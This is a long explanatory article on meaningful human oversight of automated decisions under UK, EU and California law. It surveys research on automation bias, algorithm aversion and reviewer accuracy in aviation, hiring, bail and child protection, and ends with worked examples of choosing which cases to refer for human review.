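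Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B still bans solely automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions. Other significant decisions can now be solely automated if the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

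An EU employer whose reviewers approve the system's decisions without really assessing them needs one of the three exceptions. A UK employer in the same position usually needs only to provide the safeguards, so it has less reason to pretend that its reviewers decide. The change could matter to people who claim benefit advances from the DWP. If employees decline requests mainly because the model flagged them, the refusals are probably solely automated, and the department would have to give claimants information that campaigners say it has withheld.

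In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that human involvement takes more than the "mere presence" of a human in the loop (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

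Given Green's evidence that risk scores can sway people without their noticing, a reviewer may be unable to meet the committee's demanding standard unless she records a provisional judgment before she sees the score.

None of this is binding. The committee also recommended an AI Bill and an independent statutory oversight body. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government made no commitments by its deadline for responding.

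### Article 14 of the AI Act, paragraph by paragraph

*Article 14* of the AI Act sets human oversight requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A provider of software that ranks job applicants might therefore have to consider that an employer could use the ranking to reject people automatically.

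Paragraph 3 requires measures proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For instance, the provider of a recruiting tool could have it display the parts of an application it failed to read, and could instruct the employer to have someone read those applications in full.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

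- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Most of this corresponds to knowledge of the situation and power to change it, two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer. The list does not mention time or workload, but an overseer who has all five abilities and only fifteen seconds per case will have little chance to use them.

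Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9% of them. If the same blurred photograph misleads them both, the figure could be close to 30%, and the second check may add little. EU or national law can also lift the two-person rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The wrongful arrest in Detroit was a police case, and a false match can do some of its worst harm in policing.

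### The deployer's duties and the new dates

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If following the instructions may still create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and any organisation that uses such a system to help make decisions about people must tell them so.

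"Support" is the most useful word here for an overworked reviewer because it gives a regulator some basis for asking about staffing, but the Act does not say how much support is necessary.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them through another law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley, a law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date was the deadline for public-sector systems already on the market, which otherwise would have had to comply only if their design changed significantly.

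A recruiter in the EU who uses a ranking tool today is subject to Article 22 of the GDPR but not yet to the AI Act's oversight rules. An employer that waits until December 2027 to start preparing may already be breaking the law.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on the sensitive list from the oversight rules if the provider decides that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system too, and that no authority checks the provider's decision before launch. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which limits its effect in recruitment and credit. Providers that use it must still register the system in an EU database, a duty that Cooley says the Commission tried and failed to remove.

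### Can the law make someone aware of a bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the awareness duty in paragraph 4 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found no explanation in the Act's history for why it names only automation bias. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of distrusting software that is usually right. A provider worried about penalties might encourage this distrust, for instance by constantly warning reviewers that the output may be wrong.

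Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that Article 14 of the Act places the duty only on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on fatigue, workload, training and whether reviewers have to answer for the outcome, and the deployer controls most of those. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers share the duty. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

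Enforcement is even harder. A provider could try to comply by printing a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be *effective*, so a warning that changes nothing should not count. A regulator would then have to show that reviewers were biased. One bad decision cannot show this, because the reviewer may have followed a wrong recommendation out of automation bias or read the file carefully and made an honest mistake. It usually takes many decisions, and re-creating the work as an experiment would probably cost too much.

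Often nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been, either. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider treats the results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's (0.30 / 0.40), and the tool fails the provider's test. But EU discrimination law does not use a fixed threshold, so a reviewer who lets the result stand has not necessarily made a mistake, let alone a biased one.

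The duty can still be useful because a regulator can check what the provider told reviewers about the bias, whether the interface made disagreement easy, and what the logs contain. Laux and Ruschemeier expect most cases to depend on experts who examine such records, including time stamps that suggest a lack of attention. A log in which one person approved 500 recommendations at four seconds each would be strong evidence that the oversight arrangement was not working, though it could not show what happened in any single case. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that the technical standards refer to the current state of research, which would make it harder for a provider to rely on a warning that studies had found useless.

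### California's rules for employers and businesses

California has a separate law on firing and discipline, SB 947. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must first corroborate its output. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* called the bill the first of its kind in the United States.

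"Primarily" covers more decisions than the GDPR's "solely", and resembles the Court's reasoning in SCHUFA. It also gives employers the obvious defence that the score was only one factor among several.

Lawmakers weakened the review requirement before passing the bill. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". CDF Labor Law (2026) says the version that passed lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the data that produced it or with other relevant information. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 90 minutes. The reviewer opens the scanner log, finds 90 idle minutes and confirms the recommendation. She has confirmed that the output matches the log, but she has not found out whether the scanner was broken. A conscientious reviewer could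 call the output incomplete and ask the worker. The law would support this but does not clearly require it.

The worker receives a written notice after the decision and can ask for a description of the data. Workers cannot sue under the law, and the penalty is at most $500 per violation, which gives a large employer little reason to pay for careful reviews.

California's privacy regulator has rules that cover hiring, which SB 947 does not. They apply to larger businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in areas such as employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules define human involvement unusually clearly. A person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority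 to change the result. Without such a person, the business generally has to notify people before it uses the software, offer a way to opt out or appeal, and explain the decision on request.

### A decision or a signature: the one-click recruiter

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Software scores each application and puts the 320 lowest on a list headed "not recommended". A recruiter scrolls through the names and scores for ten minutes, then clicks "reject all". Nobody receives a rejection until she clicks, so she is in the loop. The questions below help show whether she has decided anything.

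| Question | The recruiter's answer | What a real decision would need |
|---|---|---|
| What could she see? | Names and scores | The applications and the criteria for the job |
| Did she understand the score? | She knows that a high one is good | Training in what it measures and whom it tends to misjudge, such as people with career breaks |
| How long did she have? | Under two seconds per person | Time to read, and a workload that allows for it |
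| Could she disagree? | Yes, but she must justify each exception to her manager | Equal effort for accepting and rejecting the recommendation |
| Did she have a reason besides the score? | No | A reason that refers to the application |
| Does disagreement change anything? | She has made no exceptions in six months | Overrides that happen when needed and stand afterwards |
| What could the employer prove? | That she clicked | Which files she opened, for how long, and why she decided as she did |

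The first four questions are about whether she was able to decide, and a bad answer to any of them makes the rejections doubtful. The other three are about evidence that she did decide. Six months without an exception proves little alone, because the software may have been right each time, but together with two seconds per person it is strong evidence that she was not deciding.

Under the GDPR, these rejections are almost certainly solely automated. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The UK would also count them as automated, but they would usually be lawful if the employer provided the safeguards. Under California's privacy rules, the recruiter's review would not count as human involvement, since she looked only at the output. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the provider might comply fully while the employer broke Article 26 by not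 giving her the training and support to do the job.

The employer could admit that software makes the decision and look for an exception. Under the 2018 guidance, automated shortlisting may be necessary for a contract when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications. That argument is hard to make with 400 applications, because one recruiter could read the 320 rejected ones in about two days (16 hours at three minutes each).

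## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

An employer could give its recruiter every application, proper training and two full days, and still not know whether she catches the software's mistakes. Researchers have measured how well pilots, bankers, bail judges and child protection workers catch such mistakes. The results range from judges who could have done better by deciding at random to social workers who protected more children from injury once they could see a risk score.

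### Catching more errors by overriding more

The number of errors a reviewer corrects is a poor measure of her skill, because she can raise it just by overriding more often. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory instead, which measures a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones separately from her general tendency to override.

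The theory needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she overrides. (A false alarm is the reviewer's mistake, while a false positive is the software's.) Her ability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. A reviewer who overrides wrong and correct outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0, even if she corrects many errors.

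Suppose software refuses 1,000 benefit requests, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. The table compares three reviewers who are equally good at telling wrong refusals from correct ones (d′ of about 1.28) and differ only in how readily they override the software. The last column treats a wrong refusal as nine times as bad as a wrong payment.

| | Wrong refusals overturned (of 100) | Correct refusals overturned (of 900) | Wrong decisions left | Harm, counting a wrong refusal nine times |
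|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reviewer** | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| **Seldom overrides** | 14 | 8 | 94 | 782 |
| **Sometimes overrides** | 50 | 90 | 140 | 540 |
| **Often overrides** | 80 | 297 | 317 | 477 |

The reviewer who often overrides the system catches 80 errors and the one who seldom does catches 14, although they are equally skilled. If all wrong decisions count the same, only the reviewer who seldom overrides does better than no reviewer. If wrong refusals count nine times as much as other errors, she is the worst of the three.

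*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for how strong the evidence should be before a reviewer overrides. In simplified form:

strength needed = (correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a needless override ÷ cost of a missed error)

In the example, correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. If upholding a wrong refusal is as bad as overturning a correct one, the reviewer should overturn a refusal only when the evidence in the file is at least nine times as likely for a wrong refusal as for a correct one. If upholding a wrong refusal is nine times as bad, she should overturn it whenever the evidence favours the claimant at all. If an agency tells its reviewers to use their judgment but doesn't tell them how bad each mistake is, each reviewer has to choose her own threshold.

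A better ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones helps however the two kinds of error are weighted. With a d′ of 2.12 and the best threshold for equal weights, a reviewer would leave about 65 wrong decisions instead of 94.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies of people working with AI usually report accuracy, or how often people agree with the AI, and that neither measure shows whether the AI has shifted people's decision thresholds. Two benefit offices could be equally accurate while one wrongly refuses more honest claimants and the other pays more people who do not qualify.

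### Automation bias in the cockpit

The classic research on automation bias comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, distinguish two errors it causes. People make a commission error when they act on the machine's wrong advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes a test for both errors with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map and pressing a button at each of 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka's team told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid then failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

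Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so excessive faith in it does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions. This suggests that telling reviewers a system makes mistakes will not protect them much.

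The aid still improved the students' overall results, so a system can be worth having even if it causes severe automation bias. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aided students got about 11 more right among the 88 events the aid handled correctly and about 6 fewer among the 12 it got wrong. If students had behaved the same way whatever its error rate, the aid would have stopped helping once it got about one event in five wrong.

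Trained pilots have also acted on false automated warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of a fire, yet nearly all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Regulators who ask reviewers how they treat the software's advice may therefore get sincere but inaccurate answers.

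People who make a commission error may have failed to check other information, checked it and discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in. A log of the files a recruiter opened would reveal only the failure to check.

The way an office arranges the work can also cause omission errors. If reviewers see only the requests that a model has flagged, they cannot catch the ones it missed, however alert they are.

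### Ignoring good advice

People also reject correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched in only 34% of cases when the AI correctly disagreed with their initial answer, and kept their correct answer in 80% of cases when it wrongly disagreed.

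In about 21 of every 100 cases, the advice would have corrected a mistake, but people rejected it in about 14 of them. In another 13, the person had started out right and the advice was wrong, and people followed it in about 3. Rejecting good advice therefore led to about five times as many wrong decisions as accepting bad advice.

Berger and colleagues also apply signal detection, counting correct advice that people follow as a hit and wrong advice that they follow as a false alarm. On average, the hit rate was 34% and the false alarm rate was 20%, which imply a d′ of only about 0.4. People were poor at telling good advice from bad and were reluctant to follow either kind.

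Part of the reason seems to be that people are attached to their first answer. When the AI was right, a second person who judged a disputed case without seeing its advice agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people who saw the advice switched to the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, the second person still agreed with it 53% of the time, while people who saw the advice switched 20% of the time.

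This may also explain why the cockpit studies found the opposite. Skitka's students received the aid's instruction while they were still deciding what to do. In several of the datasets, including those on deepfakes and rearrest, people committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Reviewers may be more likely to follow the software's output if they see it before they have decided than if they see it afterwards.

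### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

Reviewers in hiring and lending are also supposed to catch unfair treatment. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that tested whether they do.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes, which represented work. They also received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return to the lender, which represented borrowing. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

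The researchers then asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs, and paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had done. 460 chose without AI, 474 saw grades from the fair AI and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told the AI users which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

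People followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion.

Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who chose alone favoured women. This preference disappeared when professionals used the fair AI and became discrimination against women when they used the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality. The professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally with and without an AI, so their review added their own biases to the software's bias instead of removing it.

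People departed from the fair AI's advice as often as from the biased AI's, so a manager who took their frequent departures as a sign of independent thinking might have been wrongly reassured. The result is also discouraging for the AI Act's duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias, since here even an explicit warning that the system was biased did not make people follow its advice less.

The task was artificial, and participants were paid for picking strong performers rather than for treating people fairly. Real workplaces may not encourage fairness much more, though. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they represented their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

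### Bail judges who override an algorithm

A bail judge's mistakes are hard to count. If she detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. A strict judge also sees less misconduct than a lenient one, because she releases fewer risky people.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided both problems. They studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, and compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, they compared the results with what would have happened if the court had released the 70% whom the algorithm rated safest. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court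 assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could extrapolate from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

At the same release rate, the judges' overrides increased misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance, and 90% did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

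A court could not easily have picked out the better judges. They were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the one notable difference in background.

The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling as a condition of release, and the weaker ones more often set money bail. Weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence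 while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants.

The law in this city does not allow judges to pursue aims other than preventing misconduct, though some might. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones. The study supports much of Green's pessimism about reviewers, but one judge in ten added something that the algorithm could not. Counting overrides would not have identified those judges, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did.

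Judges may also follow a recommendation without being persuaded by it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Presumably, a judge who releases a defendant on the algorithm's advice can share the blame if something goes wrong. Training judges to spot errors would not remove that incentive.

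### Child protection teams with a risk score

The best evidence for combining people with software comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and investigate about 30% of them. For a random set of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams kept full discretion and, according to their notes, looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

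Children in the households with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, even though the teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups. A broader index of harm fell by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The reduction was much larger among the most severely harmed children, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that analysis in advance.

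The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. The score mostly summarised a family's past contact with the agency. Grimon and Mills think having that summary left the teams freer to discuss the new allegation and what had changed in the family, and the discussion notes support this interpretation.

The trial compared people with the software to people without it, so it directly measured the benefit of adding software to human judgment. It is less certain whether the people improved on the software. The trial could not test this directly, because the law did not allow the county to leave any cases to the algorithm alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse by itself, which is plausible because it did not use the new allegation.

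Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 child welfare team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The meetings covered 207 reports, a random subset of which came with a risk score. When the score matched the team's view, people took it as confirmation and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one worker called "useless". When the score differed from their view, they explained it away, usually by arguing that the tool put too much weight on a family's history or did not account for the context. One team decided not to investigate a report about a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

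Only two decisions changed because of a high score, and Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions overall. One worker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

Some of these objections were sound, because the tool did not use the current report. But the tool had the same gap when its score matched the team's view, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score in those cases.

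Timing may help explain why the score seems to have mattered more in Grimon and Mills's county, where teams heard the allegation and saw the score before deliberating. In Douglas County, teams looked at the score only after they had deliberated and reached a view. If this made the difference, requiring reviewers to decide before seeing the software's output would protect them from automation bias but also make good advice easier to ignore. The evidence is thin, though, because Eiermann and colleagues recorded a small number of meetings soon after the tool arrived and did not track what happened to the children.

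A tool's influence can also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, teams that could see the score investigated fewer low-risk reports but treated high-risk reports no differently. The effects were small and came mostly in the early months. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so a bias towards disappointing results seems unlikely. An agency that evaluates a new tool only in its first few months may overestimate its lasting effect on decisions.

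### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. On this scale, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

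When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination of the two did better than either, beating people alone by 0.46. But it fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone was better than people.

One of the experiments shows both patterns. It used the same interface for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy. With the AI's help they reached 69%, which is still lower than if they had accepted its answer every time. People alone identified birds with 81% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, reviewers are least able to catch errors on the tasks where software could help them most.

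Better AI has not removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern matches the earlier one, even though almost none of the studies overlap.

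If the law requires a person to make the decision, an agency should compare how well people decide with and without the software. On average, they do better with it. If the software could lawfully decide alone, the agency should also compare the software's results with and without a reviewer. The 2024 analysis suggests that a reviewer usually improves the results where people are better at the task than the software, and makes them worse where the software is better. But results vary so much between experiments that an agency still needs to run a test in its own office.

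### Why the results differ

What reviewers catch depends largely on whether they have information the software lacks. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI did, so they could add only their own views about fairness. The Colorado teams knew the current allegation, which the tool did not use. Extra information is not enough by itself, though, since the weaker bail judges had it too and using it mostly made their decisions worse.

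To learn which information is useful, reviewers need to find out how their decisions turned out. A bail judge may hear that a released defendant committed a crime, but never learns which jailed defendants would have caused no trouble. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. Without regular feedback, a single shocking case can have too much influence, as it did on the weaker judges.

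More time can also help reviewers find errors in the software's output, but they may spend it defending a view they already hold. Skitka's students had ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and still almost never changed their minds.

When the software makes fewer errors, a smaller share of a reviewer's overrides are right. Suppose she overrides 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the outputs are wrong, about 77% of her overrides will be right. If only 1% are wrong, about 7% will be right, and in 1,000 cases she will correct 8 errors and introduce 99. A reviewer who was useful when the software was poor can therefore become harmful as it improves, unless she starts to require stronger evidence before overriding. The same arithmetic applies to people who approve an AI agent's commands,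 a task on which researchers have tested 1,053 people.

When errors are rare, a reviewer's skill is also hard to measure. If she sees only two errors and catches both, her hit rate is 100%, and the formula gives an infinite d′. Researchers usually add half an error to the number caught and one to the total, which lowers her rate to 83% (2.5 ÷ 3). The formula then gives a finite d′, but two errors are still far too few to rank one reviewer above another.

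Finally, a study may count errors against the wrong standard. The child protection tool predicted entry into foster care, but Grimon and Mills judged the teams by injuries, and the teams with the score did better on that measure. If they had judged the teams by how well their choices matched the tool's prediction, many good decisions would have looked like mistakes.

Langer and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and false alarms in detecting unfairness. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the generic AI predicted performance with about 91% accuracy and the fair one with about 85%. The experiment paid for accurate prediction, so a professional who rejected the generic AI's advice in order to treat women equally could expect to lose money.

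## Choosing the cases for review and designing the review

Reviewers do more good when many of the outputs they see are wrong, and an office can arrange this by choosing which cases to send them. Referral by confidence sends them the cases where the software's confidence is lowest. Referral by stakes sends every case where a mistake would do serious harm, regardless of the software's confidence. An office can also send a random sample of all cases, mainly to find out how often the software is wrong on cases that would otherwise go unchecked.

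### When a referral is worth its cost

An office should refer a case when the expected cost of the software's error is higher than the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's error:

chance the software is wrong × cost of its error > cost of review + chance the reviewer is wrong × cost of her error

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, apply this rule to software that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon on a given day. They assume that a false alarm is 3 times as bad as having to do one review, and that a missed warm day is 100 times as bad. If the reviewer is never wrong, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong (1 ÷ 100), and a prediction of "too warm" when that chance is above 33% (1 ÷ 3). A single threshold for both would either miss dangerous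 days or waste reviews on alarms.

The reviewer's mistakes can change which predictions are worth reviewing. Suppose she is right 90% of the time on either kind of day. The threshold for "safe" predictions barely changes, to about 1.4%. But reviewing a "too warm" prediction is never worthwhile, because she might dismiss a real alarm, at a cost of 100, while trying to prevent a false one that costs 3. A benefit office that considers a wrong refusal far worse than a wrong payment has the same reason to review refusals but not approvals.

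On 1,208 days of test data, a simple rule that referred the least confident predictions cost 0.416 units a day. A rule based on a risk estimate that combined six kinds of signal cost 0.567, although the estimate was slightly better at ranking which predictions were likely to be wrong. Another rule sent 93% of the software's errors to a reviewer, but it referred 75% of all days to do so. It cost 1.244 units a day, about twice the 0.596 units for letting the software decide everything with a threshold adjusted for the costs. The share of errors that reach a reviewer is therefore a poor way to judge a referral rule.

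A review also causes more delay when the reviewers are busy, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out. Each new referral keeps the cases behind it waiting, so a doubt that justifies a review on a quiet day may not justify one when the queue is three weeks long. Yu and colleagues show that an office that can do only a certain number of reviews should choose the cases with the largest expected benefit from review, and that each further review adds no more benefit than the one before.

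### Two thousand decisions a day

Suppose software makes 2,000 decisions a day and gets 100 of them wrong. The 400 decisions with the lowest confidence scores include 60 of those errors. If reviewers read only those 400, they catch half of the errors in them, or 30, and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct decisions they read. If the same staff must review all 2,000, they have a fifth of the time for each file and catch only a quarter of the errors, or 25.

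| Decisions reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | – | – | 100 |
| **The least confident 400** | 60 | 30 | 7 | 77 |
| **400 at random** | 20 | 10 | 8 | 98 |
| **All 2,000** | 100 | 25 | 38 | 113 |

According to Yu and colleagues, review raises accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the software on the cases they review. On the 400 decisions where the software is least confident, it is right 85% of the time and the reviewers 91%. Over all 2,000 decisions, the software is right 95% of the time and the hurried reviewers 94%, so reviewing everything leaves more errors than reviewing nothing.

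The benefit also depends on how often reviewers overturn correct decisions. If they overturned 9% of the correct decisions among the 400 instead of 2%, they would introduce about as many errors as they removed. Even perfect reviewers could not bring the total below 40 errors, because 40 are among the 1,600 decisions that nobody reviews.

### Calibration and confident errors

Those 40 errors escape review because the software reported high confidence in those decisions. Referral by confidence works only if the confidence is informative, and the usual test is calibration. Software is calibrated if about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Calibrated confidence can still be useless for choosing cases. If the software in the example reported 95% confidence in all 2,000 decisions, it would be calibrated, but nobody could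 use its confidence to choose 400 of them for review.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that to refer the right cases to a person, software needs calibration fine enough to identify where the person does better than it does. This gets harder as the person becomes more expert, and no system can fully achieve it when the person relies on information that the system cannot observe. For example, a caseworker may know from a phone call that a claimant has just left a violent partner, which explains an address that looks suspicious. Without that information, the software cannot tell that it should refer the case to her.

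This result is awkward because reviewers mainly contribute information the software lacks. An office can partly make up for this by letting caseworkers select cases for review themselves.

Confidence can also be a poor guide to the errors software makes with the information it does have. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI model GPT-5-mini with more than 420 members of the public on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. Referring questions to people based on the model's confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to establish that gain. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it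 was right.

On questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But in two of the three sets of deception questions, people and the model tended to make different mistakes, so choosing better which questions to refer to people could have helped there.

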